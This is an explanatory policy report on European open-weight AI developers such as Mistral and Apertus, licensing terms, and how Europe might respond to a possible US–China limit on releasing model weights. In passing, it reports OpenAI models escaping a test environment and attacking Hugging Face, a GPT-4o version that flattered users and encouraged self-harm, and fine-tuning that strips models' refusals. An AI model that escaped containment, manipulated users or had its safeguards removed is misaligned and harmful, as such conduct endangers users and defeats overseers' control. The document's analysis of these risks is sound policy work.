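# European open-weight AI developers and Europe's response to US–China limits on AI releases

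## What are open weights, and why would a US–China limit involve Europe?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Several European organisations publish such models, including Mistral, a company in Paris, and the Swiss AI Initiative, a project of Swiss public universities that makes the model Apertus.

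American and Chinese developers publish weights too, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) pointed out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Both governments have grown uneasy about open weights. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the US was preparing sanctions against Chinese developers and that China was considering export restrictions on them. By early December 2026 the two governments had opened a dialogue on advanced AI but had not announced a joint release limit, which is a rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on publishing the weights of some models. Such a limit would bind developers in those two countries, so European developers could go on publishing unless a European authority stopped them or they chose to stop.

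### What a downloader can do

Someone who uses a closed service such as ChatGPT sends text to the company's computers and gets text back. Someone who downloads a model can run it on their own machine, and the developer sees none of the text. This mattered, according to Uren, in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the main Western site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but the safety filters blocked the attack code they had to submit. They instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

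The hardware needed to run an open-weight model depends on the model. Some fit on a personal device. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters (another word for weights), which at one byte each take up about 675 gigabytes, far more than a laptop's memory. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) infers that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups. Z.ai, whose staff co-wrote the document, has an interest in that conclusion. The memory requirement supports it for now, but that support may weaken as hardware gets cheaper and small models improve.

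A downloader can also change the model. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on new examples, and people use it to teach a model a minor language or the vocabulary of a trade. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards too, such as the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. Some developers have tried to make refusals resistant to tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute reports in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods within minutes. Filters outside the model are even easier to bypass, since the user can leave them off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and note that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making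 synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a longer-lasting safeguard, because the model never learns the material and there is no refusal to strip away. In joint work with the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute found filtering more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues also cite a test in which filtering did not work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and they leave open whether it can work at all for skills like hacking, where harmful and useful knowledge are nearly the same.

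Finally, anyone who downloads the file can copy it and pass it on, altered or not, so the developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are published. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss-120b, a model people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A government can also have a hosted model switched off. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce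 the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A similar order could not have removed copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Removing the file from the main download sites slows its spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute, but does not end it. In a 2024 report, the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, cited Mistral's release of its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Flaws in a released model are also hard to repair, because a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

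Lawmakers have to account for technology that is already public. When China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, it excluded technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If a joint limit had the same exception, a developer who expected the limit would have a reason to publish before it took effect.

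### Degrees of openness, and licences

AI models vary in how open they are. At the closed end, a company offers its model only through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the company's servers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the important boundary at the point where the weights become public. After that, the developer can no longer tighten filters, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down.

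Open-weight models also differ from fully open ones, which come with their training data (or the means to rebuild it), code and documentation. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* (2026) entry records that the weights are freely available but that the training code and information about the training data are not. For Apertus, the index lists documented data, published code and weights saved at many stages of training. A group with more computing power could in principle use Apertus's published training method to build a stronger model. A release limit that mentioned only weights would not restrict the publication of such methods.

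Both of these models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter, sell and redistribute them as long as they keep the legal notices. A non-commercial licence allows research or private use but requires a business to make a separate agreement with the developer. The OECD (2025) holds that the choice of licence affects how many people get access and how much good or harm they can do. This is true of companies with legal departments but much less so of criminals, who get the same file under either licence. A limit meant to prevent misuse would therefore have to treat a non-commercial release like any other. The licence does affect revenue, since a developer who withholds commercial rights can still charge for them.

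### The third-country problem

Suppose that in 2027 the United States and China both forbid the publication of any model that scores above an agreed mark on tests of hacking skill. American and Chinese developers keep such models on their own servers. A company in Lyon then trains a model that scores above the mark and posts the weights online without breaking French law. People in Ohio and Shenzhen download the file that evening, so the agreement has failed to keep such a model from people in either country, even though both governments complied with it.

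This is the third-country problem, and it is harder to manage with weights than with physical goods, which customs officers can stop at a port. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) sees developers and facilities outside US jurisdiction as the real obstacle to enforcing a ban. He proposes international cooperation, above all with China. Cooperation with China would close the largest gap, because many of the strong open models are Chinese, but the company in Lyon would still be outside both countries' jurisdiction.

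MacCarthy argues that a ban could still be useful. People usually get dangerous weights from a platform like Hugging Face, and many have to run them on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An American order can reach all of these companies. This argument is strong for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them at home. It is weaker for a small model that someone can download over BitTorrent and run on a desktop computer.

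Experience with blocked platforms is mixed evidence on whether blocking stops open weights from crossing borders. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, who argue in The Wire China for joint US–China standards on open weights, note that models from Chinese companies make up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face even though China blocks the site. The block has therefore not kept Chinese weights inside China, but the figure doesn't measure how many people in China get foreign weights from the site, which is the number a joint limit would depend on.

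Whether the company in Lyon could exist depends on where the two governments set the limit. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking skill, and the open models it examined were Chinese. Euronews reported in *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) that Mistral presented its newest model, ML4, in October as the strongest open-weight AI outside China. Even that claim implies that Chinese models are stronger. If the limit were set at the level of the best closed models, probably no European model would reach it at first. But a European company might fairly soon be able to release models that US and Chinese companies could not if the limit were near the level of today's best Chinese open models.

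The prospect of such a release could also weaken the agreement, because American developers would ask why they should hold back a model when a foreign rival gives away an equally capable one. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which many companies signed in July 2026, already makes a version of this complaint. It warned US policymakers against premature restrictions that would "drive innovation overseas." Some of the signatories are themselves based overseas, in Europe, including Mistral, the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, SAP, Siemens and Nokia.

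### Who decides in Europe

"Europe" here means several actors that may disagree. The European Union has a shared AI law, the AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models it covers. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a date that BISI, a British research institute, noted in its commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If the reason for limiting a release is that the model could help someone attack a power grid, the French and German governments have their own say. National authorities, rather than the EU, also issue most export licences.

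Switzerland and the United Kingdom are outside the EU. The developers of Apertus are subject primarily to Swiss law, although the AI Act also applies to foreign developers who put a model on the EU market. Britain sets its own policy. The British government's AI Security Institute advises developers that withholding the weights of a high-risk system can be a strong defence, but this advice is not binding. In *Beyond the binary*, the Brussels think tank CFG doubts that any existing regulation can contain the risks of open-weight models once they are released.

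European AI firms also have a stake, and their interests only partly overlap with those of their governments. In August 2026 Mistral, in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, declared that every enterprise and country must control the models it uses. A company that sells independence from foreign suppliers would find it awkward to follow release limits set by the United States and China. Some governments share Mistral's view. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the idea of a "third stack", a set of AI technologies built on open models and varied hardware that would let middle powers avoid depending on either the United States or China, and finds the same logic behind the EU's efforts at technological sovereignty. The idea only works if many countries agree on common standards for buying and using AI, but it gives European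 officials a reason to keep new open models coming, whatever the two larger powers decide.

### What would count as accepting, ignoring or undercutting

The words need definitions that an outside observer could apply.

Accepting a limit means applying it, or an equivalent, at home. The clearest sign would be an EU regulation, a national licence requirement, or an AI Office decision that uses the same threshold. A firm can also accept the limit without any law, by finishing a model above the threshold and withholding its weights because of the limit. A developer with no model above the threshold has not accepted the limit, and the fact that it hasn't released one is no evidence of what it would do later.

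Ignoring a limit means that parliaments pass no laws in response, ministers treat the agreement as a matter for the US and China, and developers keep publishing models at their usual pace and on their usual terms, whether or not those models exceed the limit.

A developer undercuts a limit when it gains by releasing what American and Chinese developers may not. Signs of this would include a developer advertising a model as something its rivals are barred from offering, customers switching to it for that reason, or American and Chinese teams setting up in Europe to publish from there. A government might encourage such moves with computing power or legal guarantees. Critics of broad US export controls call them jurisdictional arbitrage, and Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* lists this among the likely results of overly sweeping restrictions.

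Ignoring the limit and undercutting it can start with the same release. If Mistral posted a model above the limit a month after it took effect, under its normal licence and on a schedule set a year earlier, that would be ignoring. If it then built a sales campaign on the absence of competitors, or if a laboratory from California opened a Paris office to do the same, that would be undercutting. Motives are hard to observe, so the two have to be distinguished by conduct. Responses may also differ within Europe. The EU could write the limit into law while a Swiss institute, with no such law at home, put its weights online.

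## What have the US and China agreed on AI so far?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to restrict the publication of any model. The written record consists of a few short passages in official statements and includes no treaty.

### From Lima to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded this in one sentence of its readout, the summary it writes after a meeting. Readouts are not legally binding, and the two leaders appointed nobody to check compliance. The promise was easy to make because neither government had said it wanted software to decide on a nuclear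 launch.

Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 came closer to the subject of open weights, producing a protocol of "best practices" for keeping advanced models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs. Taken literally, that aim conflicts with publishing the weights of such models at all, because anyone can download them. But the protocol looks more like a plan than a set of rules. The AI passages in the statements from the next summit do not mention it. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled the AI talks for Trump, still said he expected an exchange of best practices to happen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

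At a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, Bessent proposed as a next step that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal. But on the morning of September 24, before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, saw the episode as an early sign that the administration's public position did not fully match its private diplomacy.

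The private diplomacy produced a text, which the White House published as a *Fact Sheet* (2026) at the end of the three-day visit. China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the AI passages of both. Each government announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, though neither passage defines an incident. The wording is nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI".

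Nothing in these passages legally binds either country. A US president can make binding agreements with foreign governments without the Senate's consent, but only through a text that both sides mean to be binding, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two militaries went a little further on crisis communications, agreeing to sign a memorandum of understanding, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that, as late as November 17, public statements did not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert.

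Even a well-staffed incident line between the US and China would do little about model weights that people have already downloaded. After a warning from China, the US government could tell hospitals and power companies to prepare, but it could not recall the model.

### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, in a speech in New York, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release, The Straits Times reported. This was the agenda item closest to the question of what developers may publish, but exchanging testing practices would not require anyone to run the tests or withhold a model that does badly.

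Accounts of what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen differ. The Chinese state agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI, but it lists no agreement on AI. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the next day he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives a similar account, but it is a weak source, and the phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear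 in Xinhua's report.

Trump could oppose global AI regulation and still want guardrails, because a deal between two presidents is different from a set of UN rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposes global regulation, and in September he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. If he does want guardrails, he will probably want bilateral ones, and European governments, which have had no seat in these talks, might learn the terms only afterwards.

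The most specific claim to come out of Shenzhen is that the leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, so that neither country would launch a major military operation without a human taking part. Bessent said this on CNBC on November 20, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would widen the 2024 commitment from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. But the claim rests on an American minister's television interview, whereas both governments had put the Lima sentence in writing. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, also noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The reported agreement does not concern the publication of weights.

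It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had presented the Shenzhen meeting as a way to advance the dialogue, but Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no separate session, so the leaders' own conversation may have been the only one. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, they will probably have to settle the tariff cuts and the trade truce there.

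### How each government treats open models

The US has mostly not restricted open-weight models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced models to many countries. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and two months later its AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish open models. The White House's August 2026 framework does not cover open models. In response to this kind of gap, Mark MacCarthy argues that the government's risk review should include them.

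The Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's closed models in June 2026, but a developer that published its weights faced fewer legal limits, because US export rules generally do not apply to technology that is already public. To control open weights, a government would have to act before publication, when it may not know that the model exists.

Washington is more worried about open models from China. It was preparing sanctions against Chinese developers in July, and Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. American negotiators who hold that view may welcome a limit on open weights if it mainly affects Chinese companies, and Chinese negotiators would recognise this.

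China has made open models part of its foreign policy. In July 2025 its government published a global action plan on AI that called for open-source cooperation across borders, and Premier Li Qiang proposed an international body for AI. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization launched in July 2026 as that body, with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes how China pitched it to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating the technology. Open weights suit that pitch because a ministry in a poor country can run a downloaded model without paying a foreign supplier for each request.

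Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, has already shown how members might react to a limit on AI releases. When its foreign minister addressed the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology." Roytburg reads this as an attack on American chip controls, or on rules that would favour a few top models at the expense of open source. If China agreed with the United States to stop publishing its best models, it would be denying technology to its own partners, as Pakistan warned against.

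Still, China's government supports open release of AI models only while this serves Chinese interests, and it is building the legal means to stop such releases. The export controls that its commerce ministry proposed in October would spare models that are already public, but they could apply to unreleased ones.

### Proposals that would reach open weights

The two governments have so far discussed incidents and testing, but a limit on publication would require more than that. People outside government have suggested parts of such a limit. For example, Loke and Casper want joint standards, and MacCarthy suggests a ban enforced through download sites and cloud companies.

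Safety certification could combine these ideas. A developer would submit a finished model to an approved tester in its own country. The tester would try to strip the safeguards, since anyone who downloads the model can do the same, then measure how much the model could help with a cyberattack or with making a pathogen. If the model passed, the tester would issue a certificate tied to that exact file. Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart, Alibaba's ModelScope, would refuse to carry large models without a certificate. Cloud companies could refuse to run them.

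Enforcement through platforms has a great advantage because there are few platforms and very many developers. It would also cover European models, since a company in Lyon would need the certificate to post its weights on Hugging Face. The company could still put the file on its own website. Altered copies are also difficult to control. Users upload thousands of fine-tuned versions of popular models, and a certificate for the original is little use in judging a version that somebody has trained further on malware. Testing every copy would be slow and expensive, but exempting them would leave a large loophole.

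Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more gradual plan to the Security Council in September 2026. Governments would begin with small commitments that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's compliance, and a global alert system would come last. A ban on use would not forbid anyone to publish model weights, but verifying it might lead to limits on publication. No government can verify how people use a model they have downloaded, so negotiators who took the ban seriously would eventually have to consider which models people should be able to download. Anthropic sells closed models and would lose little from limits on downloads. Clément Delangue, the French chief executive of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that the greater danger was control of AI by a few companies and countries.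 He also has an interest, because his company hosts open models.

### Is a deal likely?

One reason to expect an agreement is the frequency of contact, since four meetings between the presidents in a year is a lot. Some experts quoted by Wu thought the September steps were important, even without a breakthrough, because working groups can keep problems from escalating. Both governments also have reasons to fear what criminals and terrorists could do with a capable model, and neither gains much from a weapon that anyone can use. Bessent has argued that competition need not prevent an agreement, at least on military AI.

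The obstacles are larger. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed ones, so a limit on open weights would hurt China more. China would want something in return, and Xi's main requests in September included looser chip controls. The United States kept those controls out of the AI talks and then tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington among the strains on relations after the summit.

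A deal would face opposition inside the United States too. Many companies signed Microsoft's open letter against early restrictions on open weights. Some developers might also sue. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is unclear whether it also protects model weights, which people cannot read as they can read code, and a judge could suspend a publication ban while the courts decided.

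A broad limit on open weights looks unlikely in the next few months. An exchange of testing methods looks much more likely, since Bessent has announced that he expects one and neither side would have to give up a product. If both governments came to trust the same tests, they could later find it easier to agree on a threshold for limiting releases. A serious attack using an open model could also change the politics quickly, especially if it had victims in both countries.

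### Three hypothetical limits

Europe's response would depend heavily on what a limit forbids. The three limits described here are hypothetical, and neither the United States nor China has adopted or announced any of them. Each would bind only developers in those two countries and cover only weights that developers had not yet published.

**Limit A**, a capability limit, bars developers from publishing the weights of a model that scores above an agreed level on tests of hacking or biological skill. Before scoring a model, testers would have to remove its refusals and give it the tools an attacker would use, or the score would be too low. The limit targets the danger directly and leaves a large but harmless model alone. However, users may find a way to get more out of a model months after it has passed the tests, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. A strict threshold could also deny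 defenders useful models, such as the Chinese one that Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack.

**Limit B** is a compute limit. Developers may not publish the weights of any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. Two figures have a legal history. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25, and the American export control of January 2025 used 10^26. For a standard language model, a common estimate is

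training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the lower figure. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count.) A developer can do this sum before training starts, which makes limit B the most predictable of the three. But compute is a rough guide to danger. Training methods improve, so a model below the line in 2028 may be more capable than one above it in 2026. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on much of the skill at a fraction of the cost.

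**Limit C** is a delay. Developers may publish the weights of a frontier model only after they have offered it through an API for a fixed period, such as six months, and let outside testers examine it. During that time, the developer can watch for misuse and fix faults while it still controls every copy, and defenders can fix the weaknesses that the model finds in their software. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skill. A six-month wait would increase that lag to ten to thirteen months if nothing else changed. The delay would hurt companies that compete by publishing early, and it would be awkward for universities that have no commercial service to run the model on in the meantime. It is probably the easiest of the three limits for China to accept, because Chinese developers could still eventually give their models away.

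## What does Mistral release, and on what terms?

Mistral says Large 4, which it published in October 2026, is well ahead of every other open-weight model from Europe or the United States. A limit on releases would therefore probably affect Mistral before any other European developer. But the company has not always published its best models. It has given some models away, released others for research only and kept others on its own servers.

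### The company and its computers

Three French researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, as Nolan writes in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026). Franzen reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026) that Lample's science team has grown from three people to roughly 300.

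In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion of that for about 11 percent of the company. Any shares issued since then would have reduced that percentage. The American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and Nvidia also invested. In February 2026 Mensch said annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was more than $400 million.

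Mistral cannot charge for model files it gives away, so it sells related services. Customers pay to use models on Mistral's servers, build their own models with a system called Forge, or rent computing capacity.

Mistral used to depend on computers owned by others. Its 2023 paper on its first model, Mistral 7B, thanks CoreWeave, an American firm that rents out computing, and the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. Three years later, Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Nolan that the cluster was in France and had a capacity of 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use." Owning the data centre protects Mistral from an American cloud company closing its account, but Mistral still depends on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company.

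### Licences before Large 4

Mistral released Mistral 7B in September 2023 and Mixtral 8x7B that December, both under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use. Mistral could not easily revoke this permission. It stopped hosting Mistral 7B in March 2025, but the licence on the weights continues, as systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI* notes, so people can still run the model themselves.

In February 2024 Mistral sold its new flagship, Mistral Large, only through its API. That May it introduced a Non-Production License. In July it published the weights of the 123-billion-parameter Large 2 under the Mistral Research License, or MRL (Mistral, 2024). Researchers could download and alter Large 2, but businesses needed a separate commercial licence. Anyone who passed on a copy had to attach a notice naming Mistral and the licence, and Mistral licensed the recipient directly.

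Mistral did not always release smaller models on easier terms. It released Codestral Mamba, a small coding model, under Apache 2.0 in the same month as Large 2. But that October it published no weights for the even smaller Ministral 3B, according to a mirror of Wikipedia's table of Mistral models. Device makers might pay for a model that fits on a phone, which may explain the choice. In May 2025 Mistral also withheld the weights of Medium 3, which it offered through its API.

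In December 2025, Mistral returned to Apache 2.0 with the release of Large 3, its most capable model at the time, and small models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters (Mistral, 2025). Any cloud company could now sell access to Large 3 without paying Mistral. The company was more careful with Medium 3.5 in 2026. It published the weights under a modified version of the MIT licence, another permissive licence, according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

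Commercial motives explain this history better than safety does. The research licence let anyone download Large 2, including people who might misuse it, but barred law-abiding businesses from using it commercially. A company worried mainly about misuse would have kept the weights private and let businesses use the model on its servers. Mistral's past decisions to withhold models are therefore not evidence that it would withhold one because of a release limit.

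### Total and active parameters

Large 3 has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them to process any one token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. The layer then combines their outputs and passes the result to the next layer. Each of these layers has its own router, and different tokens may go to different experts.

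Total parameters are all the weights in the file, and active parameters are those used to process one token. The amount of computation depends mostly on the active parameters, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token when the model runs. Memory depends on the total, because the router may select any expert for the next token. Mixtral 8x7B uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token, but Mistral's *Model weights* page lists a minimum of 100 gigabytes of memory.

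Large 2 has no experts and uses all its parameters for every token. Large 4 stores more than eight times as many parameters but does less than half the arithmetic per token. Published counts of Large 4's active parameters differ because some leave out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. The count is 49 billion without those layers and 52 billion with them, as Cornelißen explains in *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

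| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7.3 billion | 7.3 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | undisclosed | undisclosed | API only |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | 123 billion | Research licence |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | undisclosed | undisclosed | API only |
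| Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | about 1 trillion | 49 billion | Mistral's own licence |

The distinction would matter under a compute limit such as limit B, because training compute also depends on active parameters. A developer could add experts, which often makes a model somewhat more capable, while barely increasing the training compute that counts toward the limit.

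### How Mistral released Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026. Anyone could use the model through an API, but the weights stayed on Mistral's servers. Ordinary users got a moderated service. Cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities got the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities, so they could look for dangerous behaviour under realistic conditions. Mistral was already advertising the model as open-weight, but three days into the preview its documentation listed both the weights and the licence as "coming soon" (Le Recul, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026).

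Mistral had spent about two months training the model from scratch, using newer chips than it used for Large 3 and somewhat more than that model's 3,000. It continued training during the preview with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets feedback and learns to favour the approaches that work. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work done through typed commands, rose from 28 to 41 percent in three weeks. Early testers asked for more control over how long the model reasons, and Mistral added two shorter settings, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

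On October 29 Mistral put Large 4's weights on Hugging Face. It had told Franzen to expect them on October 27, though it had publicly announced only an end-of-month release. Mistral said testing with governments and corporate users had improved the model's performance, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026). On October 31 Mistral marked Large 3 as deprecated in its documentation and told developers to use Large 4 for new work.

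Limit C would require a developer to offer a hosted service first, then allow outside testing, then release the weights. Mistral followed this order voluntarily, but over 23 days rather than six months. Because of the short schedule, testers examined the model while it was still improving. Unless they received each new version, they based part of their judgement on a weaker model than the one people can now download.

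The download comes in two versions. Cornelißen reports that the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. The compressed version, which stores most weights in about four bits each, needs four similar chips. Both are too large for a home computer, but a company with a modest server room could run either one, as could anyone able to rent the hardware.

The day after the release, Cornelißen noted that a detailed technical report was still to come. Mistral is preparing a separate variant for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. According to SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, only vetted corporate partners will get this variant, and they may use it only on their own systems or where the owner has explicitly agreed.

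The main safety figure in the release announcement is the share of harmful cyber-related requests that Large 4 refuses. Mistral tested the model on the cyber-related prompts from three public collections of harmful requests, and it refused 96.6 percent on average. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 94 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also Chinese, refused 51 percent. An attacker whose request is refused can reword it and try again. A few dozen training examples can also remove such refusals, so the figure for the model as Mistral ships it is a poor guide to what a determined downloader could get from it.

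In August, Mistral published Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images for unsafe content. A hospital could use it as a filter for Large 4, but as with any outside filter, people who download Large 4 don't have to use it. Mistral also publishes compliance documents for its models. Its legal website lists Large 3 as a general-purpose AI model, a category in the AI Act, and offers the documentation for download.

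### What the Large 4 licence allows

Mistral wrote a new licence for Large 4. The Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License is a modified MIT licence that lets people use, change, retrain and redistribute the model, commercially or not, as long as they pass on the licence notice. However, a company that sells "model as a service", or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate agreement with Mistral for any commercial use.

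Cornelißen gives the most detailed account of what counts as selling model as a service. A company does so if outsiders reach the model through an API or a hosted endpoint and have substantial control over its inputs, settings or training data. A law firm can run Large 4 internally without asking Mistral, and a software company can build it into an accounting program as long as customers use it only through fixed features. The status of a product that lets customers type almost anything is less clear, because the licence does not define how much control is too much. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is less restrictive for small hosting companies, since it requires a separate agreement only from groups with more than $20 million in revenue, while Mistral has no such threshold.

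The restriction protects Mistral's income. At release, Mistral charged $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, about half its list prices at the start of the preview. Without the restriction, a larger cloud company could perhaps have charged even less for the same model, as it was free to do with Large 3. The restriction also applies to European hosting companies, which is awkward because Mistral promotes European independence in AI.

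A licence like this could also improve safety somewhat. Most people will never own eight B300 chips, so they will use Large 4 through a host, which legally needs Mistral's agreement. Mistral could agree only if the host monitors for misuse. This would not stop hosts that ignore the licence or people who rent bare machines and load the weights themselves, but it would give Mistral some influence over the easiest way to use the model.

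### The case for defenders

Mistral's main argument for publishing a model with strong hacking skills is that defenders need one. Developers of closed models train them to refuse requests that look like attacks, as much defensive work does. Someone who wants to fix a flaw usually has to prove first that it is real by writing an input that triggers it, which is also how an attacker starts. Mistral adds that a company can lose access to a hosted model in the middle of an incident, and that attackers already get round the safeguards of closed models.

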